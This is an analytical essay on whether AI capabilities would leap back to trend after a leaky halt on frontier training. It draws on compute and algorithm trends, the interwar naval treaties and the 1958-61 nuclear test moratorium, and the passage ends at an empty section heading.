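# What happens to AI capabilities when a leaky halt on frontier training ends

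## How a halt can leak, and what a jump at its end would be

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers train them by running a very large mathematical model over data and adjusting it a little at each step, using thousands of specialised chips. The chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them are together called compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

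A halt on frontier training, which many sources call a pause, would stop developers from training systems above a set level of compute or capability. Its supporters want time to learn how to control advanced systems before anyone builds stronger ones, and some people in the industry back the idea. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of rules that Washington could impose on American companies by itself.

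Critics worry that a halt could replace steady progress with a standstill followed by a jump. If chips keep accumulating and research continues while the largest training runs are paused, developers might quickly make up the lost ground when the halt ends. How seriously to take this worry depends on what the halt stops.

### What a halt forbids and what it leaves free

Most proposals cap the arithmetic in a single training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one multiplication or addition). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty of this kind, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.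 Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is low by industry standards, since the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To make the cap enforceable, the draft also bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Much stays legal under the draft. People can still use existing models, factories can still make chips, which inspectors track, and developers can still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But the draft restricts research on better general-purpose training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adopts the same combination of a compute ceiling, monitored data centres and research limits.

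Without the research limits the rule is much weaker. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes an upper limit on training compute as the basic case and says it would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving systems trained under the limit. The AI Futures Project's simplest option has a similar gap. It would require companies to spend all their compute on inference (running finished models for customers). Companies could no longer train at the frontier, but they might generate training data for later use, and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

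Each of these is a leak, meaning progress that continues during a halt and brings later capabilities closer. Some leaks are lawful, like the efficiency work just described. Others come from secret projects or from countries that never joined.

### Three reserves and the word "overhang"

Chips keep accumulating during a halt that restricts their use but not their production. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training, so it quadruples during a one-year halt and grows sixteenfold during a two-year halt. That growth rate is an assumption, and a halt would itself affect it, since companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to run on them. Scher and colleagues considered having governments scrap the existing chips and the supply chain behind them, in which case a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to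 rebuild. They kept the chips in place to preserve safe uses of current AI, and accepted a shorter warning time. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* leaves open whether a slowdown should also cover chip accumulation.

The second reserve is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer two years into a halt could train under the 10²⁴ ceiling a system that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts research. It also favors halting early, because an AI able to automate much of AI development could help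 find algorithms that compensate for restricted hardware, and a ceiling on training would not stop people running that AI.

There is some evidence that a compute limit also slows the growth of this reserve. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example of strong gains under restricted access to chips, but adds that the model's most important innovations work best at scale. Researchers who cannot run large experiments may overlook such methods, or find them but be unable to exploit them until the limit is lifted.

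If both trends continued undisturbed through a two-year halt, effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would end up 16 × 9 = 144 times higher than at the start. This is an upper bound based on two assumed trends, and nobody has measured such an increase.

The third reserve is covert progress, which Scher and colleagues say can come from countries outside the agreement or secret state-backed projects inside it. A covert project's lead can appear in a single day because it has already built a system, while chips and algorithms still have to be turned into one after the restart. The other reserves also contribute to covert progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that growing compute lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner, even if it starts with the same capability gap.

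Writers use "overhang" for several of these things. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by scaling up training. This could be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. A reader's comment on the post applies the word to inference: GPT-4 took perhaps 10,000 chips to train and perhaps 8 to run, so a single training cluster could host a great many copies. Others mean efficiency gains that developers left unused while compute was plentiful. Here, overhang means unused capacity, in hardware or in methods, that would let developers raise capabilities quickly once allowed. This excludes covert systems, which are already in use, though they can produce the same jump in capabilities.

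A capability jump is progress after a halt that is faster than progress before it, either as a sudden step or as a period of rapid growth. An overhang can exist without a jump. If the ceiling is permanent, the spare capacity goes unused, and if governments raise the ceiling slowly, developers can use that capacity only as fast as the ceiling rises.

### Two limiting cases

How much of the delay lasts depends on the pace of progress after the halt. AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so every later capability is late by the length of the halt. In the other, an underlying curve of progress continues during the halt, and developers return to it once they are free to. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two but does not know where.

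In the second model, even full catch-up growth leaves a delay for capabilities that would have arrived during the halt. Suppose a two-year halt has no leaks and capabilities return to trend as soon as it ends. Those due one month into the halt arrive 23 months late, those due one month before it ends arrive one month late, and those due after it ends arrive on time.

Several things push progress after a halt towards its old rate. Developers learn by iteration, so a team should do better on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and a halt removes that intermediate practice. Progress also feeds on itself, because better systems speed up research, earn revenue, attract investment and talent, and generate useful data. A halt weakens each of these feedback loops. AI Impacts concludes that they make a complete return to trend less realistic than it first appears.

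A thought experiment in the post helps locate the disagreement. Suppose someone had done a GPT-4-sized training run in 2018. How much weaker than GPT-4 would the model have been? If much weaker, then chips alone add little capability, and a halt that also froze methods would keep most of the delay it caused. If not much weaker, then stockpiling chips is nearly equivalent to stockpiling capability.

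Algorithmic progress would also push capabilities towards the trend. Research that stays legal below the ceiling keeps improving methods, so a restart would combine new algorithms with new chips. Some critics add that a ceiling would push researchers into algorithmic work they would otherwise neglect. AI Impacts doubts this, arguing that staff do not switch so easily to algorithmic work, that companies are not short of money for it, and that they already had every reason to pursue such gains. That argument concerns extra effort and does not rule out the algorithmic progress that would have happened anyway.

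How a halt ends matters as much as the stock. A ceiling can disappear abruptly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government is alarmed by a rival's progress. Finke points out that developers who are confident an agreement will lapse on a known date can use the time before then to prepare a larger effort. The philosopher Toby Ord warns, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a moratorium could leave many actors crowded just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts.

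### Time bought, and the speed afterwards

Time bought is how much later a given capability level arrives than it would have without the halt. It depends on the level, so a single figure such as "two years" can mislead. Three quantities need to be kept separate: the time bought at the level where the halt fell, the time bought at later levels, and the peak speed after the restart. In Gan's model of a pause with growing compute, the level just above the frozen frontier arrives late by the full length of the pause. Later levels arrive less late, and developers cross each of them faster.

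During a halt, researchers can test existing systems and study their internals, and governments can build inspection bodies. The value of this work depends on whether the lessons carry over to stronger systems. Gan's scenario, whose numbers rest on judgments rather than measurements, considers a 12-month pause at the start of the period when AI begins to automate AI research, with the freed compute going to safety work. The pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if safety knowledge keeps its full value, and by 44 if half of it fades as capability rises. Both figures assume that developers afterwards follow the same path at the same pace as they would have without the pause.

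A month at later capability levels is probably worth more than a month at earlier ones. The AI Futures Project argues this against crude slowdowns, which gain most of their extra time at relatively low capability. It says that moving too fast is more dangerous later, and that later AI systems could help with safety research and governance. AI Impacts also argues that time is most valuable close to dangerous capability levels, when researchers can see what powerful systems look like. If this is right, catch-up growth removes the more valuable time. Gan's model allows for an opposing effect, since safety knowledge gained early protects every later level if it keeps its value.

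The peak speed of progress determines the shortest time anyone has between one system and the next. AI Impacts asks how much better two years of progress spread over two years would be than a two-year pause followed by the same progress all at once. The answer depends on how risk responds to speed, which is disputed. In Gan's model, the danger of building a stronger system depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, so crossing the later levels quickly reduces the time spent exposed to risky systems. If the danger instead rises more than in proportion to speed, as it might if testers and regulators cannot keep up, faster catch-up could add risk.

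### A worked illustration

Suppose a halt lasts 24 months, and a secret project progresses at 40 percent of the normal rate throughout. If we measure capability in months of normal progress, the visible frontier ends the halt 24 months behind trend. The secret project has advanced 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 months past it, so the hidden frontier is 14.4 months behind trend. More generally, if a halt has length *T* and the secret project runs at a fraction *λ* of the normal rate, the hidden frontier ends up *T*(1 − *λ*) behind trend, and disclosure alone moves the visible frontier forward by *λT*.

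Suppose next that the project discloses everything on the day the halt ends and others can use its results at once. The table shows four capability levels under these assumptions.

| Level, in months of normal progress above the frozen frontier | Date without a halt | Date in the secret project | Date in public | Public delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | month 0 | month 0 | month 24 | 24 months |
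| 4.8 | month 4.8 | month 12 | month 24 | 19.2 months |
| 9.6 | month 9.6 | month 24 | month 24 | 14.4 months |
| 21.6, if the old pace resumes | month 21.6 | – | month 36 | 14.4 months |
| 21.6, if the pace doubles for six months | month 21.6 | – | month 30 | 8.4 months |

The public sees 9.6 months of progress in one day, although nobody's research has sped up. Inside the project, that progress took two years, longer than it would have without the halt. Whether those two years did any good depends on who had access to the new systems. AI Impacts notes that safety researchers could get much of the benefit without a public release if developers shared the systems with them, but that society seems to need wide deployment in order to adapt. A secret project probably wouldn't share its systems with safety researchers or deploy them widely.

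The remaining 14.4 months of delay last only if development resumes at the old pace. If chips accumulated during the halt and let developers work at twice that pace, each month after the restart would cut the delay by one month. Six such months would reduce it to 8.4 months, as in the last row, and six more would reduce it to 2.4. This would shrink the delay only for the higher levels, and the level just above the frozen frontier would still be delayed by 24 months whatever happens next.

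## The interwar naval treaties and the search for earlier examples

Other technologies have stopped and started again, so their history can be used to test the idea that AI capabilities would leap back to trend after a halt. Jeffrey Heninger did this in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), and he answers the title question "No" in his summary.

### What Heninger looked for

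Heninger looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a regulation, stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving. The input is chips for AI, engines for vehicles, and steel for large structures. When the interruption ended, the better input should have produced a burst of growth that returned the technology to its old trend. He excluded cases in which progress stopped because engineers had run out of ways to improve a design, since a government halt on AI would be a different kind of event.

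He searched AI Impacts' set of 21 case studies, which mostly track record performance, and the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly give average cost and output over time. He looked through their several hundred graphs for a clear trend followed by a flat stretch and a steep climb back. He also thought of technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised again.

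The closest match was the land speed record, the highest speed of any land vehicle over a kilometre or a mile. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War had drawn industry into weapons, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Engines improved throughout, but jet engines went to military aircraft first, and private buyers had little access to them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. This was still a capability jump, even though speeds stopped just short of the trend that Heninger had fitted to the records of 1920 to 1940. Progress then stalled again.

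Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, but no outside force had held them back. Their capacity grew steadily, paused, then quickly returned to trend. Each earlier generation of cable had needed one major design change, while the step from the third to the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts without outside restraint, as physicists reached the limits of one design and moved to another.

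Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is the clearest case of a ban that ended completely. Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so costs might have dropped sharply afterwards. Heninger found no usable cost data, so he relied on consumption, which was lower after the ban than before it. This is weak evidence against a sudden fall in cost, since people may drink less for many reasons.

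His last example is about what people expect from nuclear power. American nuclear plants were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates say lighter rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, back to 1960s levels. An overhang model that extended the old trend to the present would predict a factor of about a million. But that trend rests on four years of data, from 1963 to 1966, and nobody has lifted the rules, so the example shows only that advocates don't expect costs to jump back to the old trend.

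Heninger offered reasons for the lack of examples. Governments seldom end bans completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and the guidelines that replaced it a year later were stricter than the rules before the halt. Bans also scare off investors and, more slowly, talent. A halted industry buys less of its input, so the input may improve more slowly. For AI, this depends on whether the chip supply would keep growing. The first reason makes it less likely that a halt would end completely, but it has no bearing on what would happen if one did.

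### A treaty that stopped battleships

A reader proposed a better counterexample, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. None of Heninger's own cases involved rival states that agreed to hold back a strategic technology and later resumed, but the naval treaties and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 both did.

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race in battleships. The text they signed with France and Italy, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits on capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches:

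| Power | Capital ships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed not to start building any for ten years from November 1921. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this "battleship holiday" by five years.

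The treaty measured a ship by its "standard displacement", its weight fully equipped but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the United States asked for this because its ships had to cross the Pacific, and counting fuel would have penalised them. The limit therefore did not account for range, a real military advantage, much as a cap on training compute does not account for better data and algorithms.

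### How each navy got around the limits

According to Naval Gazing, a blog on naval history, the powers' methods did not divide as neatly by country as the reader who raised the case described. That reader said the Americans built better ships within the weight limits, the British exploited a loophole, the Italians misreported weights, and Japan left when the limits began to constrain it.

The Americans used loopholes as well. The treaty let each power convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US navy could not make good carriers of the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at that weight, so it used a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack. Both ships were officially listed at 33,000 tons but displaced 36,000. The British decided that a ban on altering the mounting of main guns did not stop them from increasing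 the guns' elevation to extend their range. The Americans at first read the ban more strictly, then did the same.

Japan cheated extensively on tonnage, and the *Mogami* class of cruisers was probably the worst offender. A commenter on the blog Naval Gazing adds that these ships carried 6-inch guns on turret rings sized for 8-inch ones. If so, Japan had designed them to take heavier guns once the rules no longer mattered. But the blog's author estimates that a navy could hide only perhaps 30 percent of excess weight before the fraud became increasingly obvious. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) adds that an opponent's "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons was still better to face than a 20,000-ton ship with bigger guns.

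Much of the evasion was legal. The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of ships below the capital-ship line, so navies built cruisers right up to it, at 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The 1930 treaty limited those heavy cruisers, and the United States turned to light cruisers that could also reach 10,000 tons but carried guns of about 6 inches. A further treaty in 1936 cut new cruisers to 8,000 tons. Toby Ord fears that an AI moratorium would cause the same crowding just below a threshold, which in the naval case continued through two rounds of amendment.

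The treaty system broke down over several years. Italy laid down two battleships in 1934, Germany had begun one by 1935, and France began another that year. At the conference that opened in 1935, Japan demanded parity in smaller ships and the abolition of battleships and carriers. It withdrew when Britain and the United States refused to change the tonnage ratios. Total tonnage limits then lapsed, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936.

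### What happened to the fleets afterwards

Heninger looked up the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The data seemed to show an overhang for the US navy, possibly one for the Italian navy, and none for the other great powers. The US navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold, from about 1.96 million tons in 1940 to 11.27 million in 1945.

Naval Gazing's author then persuaded Heninger not to trust the numbers, arguing that the series mixed warships with auxiliaries and active ships with reserves, was wrong by a factor of ten in places, and had no replacement accurate even to within a factor of two. *Power at Sea*, by Crisher and Souva, describes a dataset covering exactly those years, quite possibly the same one. Its stated rules include only active warships above a minimum size and armament, which seems inconsistent with the complaint about auxiliaries and reserves, though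 the data may still contain errors. Crisher and Souva also warn that tonnage does not show how well a navy would fight. An update, *Power at sea 2.0* (2026), adds 20 variables and more detail on fleet composition, so someone could now repeat Heninger's comparison with better data.

Ship counts avoid some of these problems. The table combines the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels* for the early years with *U.S. Navy Active Ship Force Levels, 1940-1949* for the later ones.

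| US navy, active ships | Nov 1918 | July 1921 | July 1923 | 1940 | Dec 1941 | Dec 1943 | Dec 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 39 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| Fleet carriers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 28 |
| Escort carriers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 71 |
| Cruisers | 31 | 10 | 13 | 37 | 37 | 48 | 72 |
| Destroyers | 110 | 68 | 103 | 185 | 171 | 332 | 377 |

The number of battleships, the type the treaties had halted, never came close to its 1918 level, even in a world war. The rapid growth was in carriers. The reader who proposed the example counted a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a fleet carrier and calculated an 8.4-fold wartime increase. The same weighting applied to the counts above gives 7.3 fleet-carrier equivalents in December 1941 and 49.3 four years later, a 6.8-fold increase. The reader argued that this was overhang in the relevant sense because aircraft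 had improved throughout the 1930s while few ships were built, and the navy then flew the improved aircraft from many new carriers.

### Treaty or war

Judging by the timing, the war explains most of this growth better than the end of the treaties does. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, but the US navy still had 15 battleships in 1940, the number the 1930 treaty had left it. Part of that lag is construction time. Battleships took so long to build that, according to Naval Gazing, no power ever laid one down after entering a war and finished it in time to fight. But carriers and destroyers were quicker to build, and their numbers surged only after 1941. A U.S. Naval Institute article on wartime building begins its account of the expansion with the "limited emergency" that President Roosevelt declared in September 1939, days after war broke out in Europe.

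Before the war, money seems to have constrained the American fleet more than the treaties did. The navy had gone from 39 battleships to 22 by July 1921, four months before the Washington conference opened. Naval Gazing argues that neither the American nor the British government would have paid for another arms race, so fleets would probably have been about the same size without the treaties. According to the Navy Secretary's report for fiscal 1941, on the Naval History and Heritage Command website, the navy was funded for only 85.6 percent of the crew its ships needed in 1939 and 87.2 percent in 1940. Congress then paid for the enlisted force to grow from 144,824 to 264,123 within a year. France and Italy started no new capital ships during the original ten-year holiday, even though the treaty allowed them to in 1927, 1929 and 1931.

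Heninger drew a similar conclusion, replying that a rich country's naval tonnage mostly reflects the international situation and the share of national income it spends on ships, and is a poor guide to the underlying technology. The blog's author added that without the treaties or the war the United States would not have had more than 30 fleet carriers in 1945.

Still, some of the surge drew on shipbuilding capacity kept up during the treaty years. American yards had kept building the types that remained legal: seven government and seven private yards built destroyers between 1935 and 1941, and three private yards had built carriers. In Britain, the long holiday left private battleship builders without such work and did them terrible damage. Admiral David Beatty, one of Britain's delegates in Washington, had argued unsuccessfully for slow continued construction instead. A country's capacity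 after the limits ended depended heavily on the work it had been allowed to continue.

The naval record gives little reason to expect a rush if a ceiling on AI training expires quietly. But if the ceiling collapses because one power fears another, governments may spend heavily just as developers gain access to accumulated chips and methods. The build-up would also face less delay than a naval one, because shipyards needed years to build a fleet, whereas developers can start a training run on installed chips soon after the rules change.

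### The compute objection

A commenter on Heninger's study questions the choice of comparison, arguing that most technologies advance only as fast as research on the technology itself, so cheaper inputs have little effect. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a halt.

Heninger's cases lend this some support. Cable designers had to solve problems specific to cables, and accelerator builders needed new kinds of accelerator, so no stock of inputs could have advanced their work. The land speed record depended far more on a single component that others were developing for their own purposes, and it is the only case where a burst of growth followed an outside interruption.

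The land speed record differs from AI in another way. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so their absence could not slow engine development, whereas AI developers are among the largest customers for the chips they use.

Heninger also suggests that progress might have been smoother if speed records had mattered more, because someone would have fitted a jet engine to a car sooner. That reasoning works when nothing forbids an early attempt. Under a legal ceiling, people can't make gradual progress except in secret, and strong interest would more likely shorten the delay after the ceiling is lifted. The five years between the Boeing 707 and the first jet-powered record may therefore be a poor guide to how long AI developers would take once a halt ends.

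### How much the missing precedents are worth

Most of the technologies in Heninger's "several hundred graphs" may never have been interrupted by a war or a ban while an input improved, and he gives no count of those that were. Suppose that overhang followed half of all such interruptions. With three suitable cases, a search would still find no example one time in eight, and with ten, about one time in a thousand. Among the cases he describes in detail, only the land speed record and Prohibition had an outside interruption that ended. The land speed record showed a partial jump, and Prohibition lacks cost data.

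Heninger's search gives good reason to doubt that a halted technology automatically returns to its old trend, which is one of the two limiting cases for AI. It also documents ways in which a halt can erode the capacity to catch up, as happened to Britain's shipbuilders. It gives much weaker reason to expect no jump at all, particularly if a halt stops the use of a key input but not its production. Heninger calls overhang plausible and bad but denies that it should be the default expectation, and that judgment holds up. He also thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. That forecast depends on how much compute a halt would leave waiting and how quickly developers could turn it into capability, which can't be determined from the history of ships or racing cars.

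## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Unlike the naval treaties, which limited what countries could own, the nuclear test moratorium stopped an activity that resembles a frontier training run. Nuclear tests were large, expensive experiments that designers used to learn whether a new idea worked at full scale. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no tests for 34 months, but their weapons laboratories stayed open. The Soviet Union then resumed testing with two days' notice.

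### A stop without a treaty

The moratorium rested on separate declarations. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open, and might renew the suspension year by year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to the talks but not to the suspension, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a declassified history by a scientist who led the test division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, then stopped. Britain also stopped, and the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* dates the three-power moratorium from November 1958 to September 1961.

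The moratorium had no signed agreement and no inspectors to check compliance. By late April 1961 the negotiators in Geneva had met 300 times without settling how to verify a permanent ban. Seismic instruments could not yet reliably identify small underground explosions, so the United States and Britain wanted inspections on Soviet territory. They first asked for up to 20 a year and later for 12, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. From March 1961 it also wanted a three-person executive to run the inspection system, with a Soviet veto.

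The United States changed its testing in anticipation of the moratorium. The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives 32 American tests for 1957 and 77 for 1958, so some tests that would otherwise have taken place in 1959 were probably held early. The final series, in September and October 1958 after Eisenhower's announcement, dealt almost entirely with the safety of new designs, according to the Los Alamos report *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987).

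### France, tiny explosions and a new Arctic range

The moratorium leaked in all three ways that a halt on AI training might: through a country outside it, work below the threshold, and secret preparation.

France never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth on 25 April 1961. The tests made France a nuclear power but did not threaten the lead of the other three, and their greater effect was on the negotiations. In March 1961 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the Americans and the British of prolonging the talks to give France, their ally, time to test. After the fourth test he said that further French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume testing, and the Soviet Union repeated the complaint when it announced on 30 August that it would resume. The complaint may have been partly a pretext, since the Soviet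 Union was building a new test range during the talks.

The work below the threshold was American and began with a safety problem. Most older bombs kept some or all of their nuclear material apart from the high explosive that compresses it. Newer, more compact designs kept the two together, so designers had to ensure that an accident setting off the explosive at any one point would not cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, who had used the break in testing to re-examine earlier results, reported that several weapons in the stockpile or about to enter it might fail this requirement. The finding put four weapon systems in doubt, and the government halted production of some of them.

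Los Alamos proposed to investigate with hydronuclear experiments, in which researchers detonate a weapon's high explosive around so little uranium or plutonium that a chain reaction barely starts, if at all. They then add material in small steps over successive experiments. Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and the laboratory was told that this was "not a nuclear weapon test". The first took place on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, and Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released the equivalent of 0.4 pounds of high explosive, while a one-kiloton test, small by the standards of the time, releases the equivalent of about two million pounds.

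These experiments advanced American weapons very little. Thorn and Westervelt say the experiments could contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new compact weapons, because the most important reactions in these weapons begin only after a sizeable nuclear explosion is under way. The experiments did help preserve the ability to test. Much of the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other work within a year of the halt, and the programme brought together a new team, which restored some of the skills the United States needed in 1961.

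Soviet preparation for further tests was the leak with the largest consequences. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Soviet Union built an extensive range on this Arctic archipelago during the moratorium, especially for atmospheric tests of around 100 megatons (equivalent to 100 million tons of TNT). The paper draws on Russian publications that appeared after censorship eased.

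American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was also testing in secret. In August 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that this was feasible but that there was no evidence either way. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, did not believe it had happened. Later Russian data support him for Novaya Zemlya, showing no explosions there between 1958 and September 1961. The Soviet Union had therefore built up the site, crews and devices to resume testing at full speed on a day of its own choosing, rather than the hidden capability that a secret AI project would gain by advancing during a halt.

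### The resumption

On 28 August 1961 the Soviet Union warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. It announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. Ogle's book counts 45 Soviet tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. That count may be low, because Soviet test records were still secret when the book appeared.

On 30 October a bomber dropped the largest device ever exploded. Its official yield is 50 megatons, but Khalturin and colleagues put it at 58, the figure in early Russian publications, and the American history gives 63. The bomb weighed 26 tons and hung mostly outside the aircraft. It destroyed every building in a settlement 55 kilometres away and broke some windows as far as 900 kilometres away. According to the scientific director of the Soviet laboratory that designed the bomb, it could have yielded up to 100 megatons with a full load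 of nuclear fuel.

On 3 September, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that produced fallout. The Soviet Union held its second and third tests on the next two days, and on 5 September Kennedy announced that the United States would resume testing underground. The first American test followed on 15 September. The United States did not resume atmospheric testing in the Pacific until April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. Britain also resumed in 1962, testing jointly with the Americans in Nevada.

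The table lists the official American counts beside the figures from Khalturin and colleagues for atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union exploded almost all its largest devices. It leaves out Soviet tests elsewhere and the joint American-British tests (two in 1962 and four in 1963). It also omits American yields, because the official list gives many of them only as ranges.

| Year | US tests | Soviet atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya | Total yield of those Soviet tests, megatons |
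|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1958 | 77 | 24 | 16.2 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 24 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 35 | 132.7 |
| 1963 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Figures for the whole Soviet programme show the same change. *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, a table on atomicarchive.com, lists 61 tests and about 24 megatons for 1956 to 1960, then 163 tests and about 230 megatons for 1961 to 1965. Nearly all of the yield in the second period came from tests at Novaya Zemlya in 1961 and 1962.

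### What the surge consisted of

The number of American tests looks like catch-up growth, but how complete the catch-up was depends on the baseline. The United States averaged about 23 tests a year from 1955 to 1957, and at that rate it would have held about 91 from 1959 to 1962. It held 106, making up the whole shortfall within 16 months of resuming. If the baseline also includes the rush of 1958, the average rises to about 36 tests a year, and the country was still some 39 tests short at the end of 1962. The second baseline seems too high, since some of the 1958 tests were held only because a halt was coming.

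Catch-up explains much less of the Soviet yields. At the 1958 rate, tests at Novaya Zemlya would have yielded about 65 megatons in total from 1959 to 1962, but they yielded about 219. The site had a little over twice as many tests in 1961 and 1962 as in 1957 and 1958, and the average yield per test was more than four times as high. Soviet yields had been climbing steeply before the halt, so an uninterrupted programme might have reached very large bombs anyway, but two years of earlier data are too few to estimate how soon.

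Some of the Soviet devices must have been designed or built before the halt ended, because a laboratory could hardly have conceived 45 tests in the weeks after a decision to resume. In late July 1961 Khrushchev told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that his scientists favoured a 100-megaton bomb, and that he already had the rockets to lift it but needed to test the bomb itself. The Americans had a smaller stock of their own. In May Bradbury had written that Los Alamos had five devices on the shelf, which it could test about two weeks apart if it had suitable facilities. The test lists give the date of each explosion but not of each design, so there is no good way to work out what share of the surge had built up during the halt.

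Unresolved faults in American weapons also accumulated during the moratorium. The hydronuclear experiments let Los Alamos specify a safer version of one weapon that was about to enter production, but nobody could predict the new version's yield without a full test. The weapon had to wait until after the moratorium, and its designers then needed a long series of tests to make it both safe and adequate. Resumed testing also exposed unforeseen reliability problems in the stockpile, so part of the surge in American testing went on repairs. Bradbury and his colleague Carson Mark had not expected dramatic advances from a resumption. In July 1961 they told the White House that it might double the yield per pound of the larger weapons and make smaller ones somewhat more efficient.

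Political signalling is clearest in the October bomb, which accounted for well over half of Novaya Zemlya's yield in 1961. Without it, the site's total that year would have been about twice that of 1958. The Soviet Union had publicized designs for bombs of this size in its August announcement. Khrushchev had also linked the pressure to test with the crisis over Berlin, where East Germany closed the border in mid-August. When the third Soviet test came two days after Kennedy offered a ban on atmospheric tests, he took it as a contemptuous reply.

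The United States also used its first test after the halt as a signal. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American weapons, decided that holding the test on time mattered more than collecting data. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for a schedule for a first explosion large enough for foreign observers to feel. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, objected that an almost immediate test would support the Soviet claim that the United States had been preparing all along.

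Catch-up mostly explains the number of tests, at least for the Americans, while the enormous Soviet yields had more to do with new designs and shows of strength. Design work and shows of strength can't be cleanly separated, because a test staged to impress an opponent still produces data.

### Who gained from being ready

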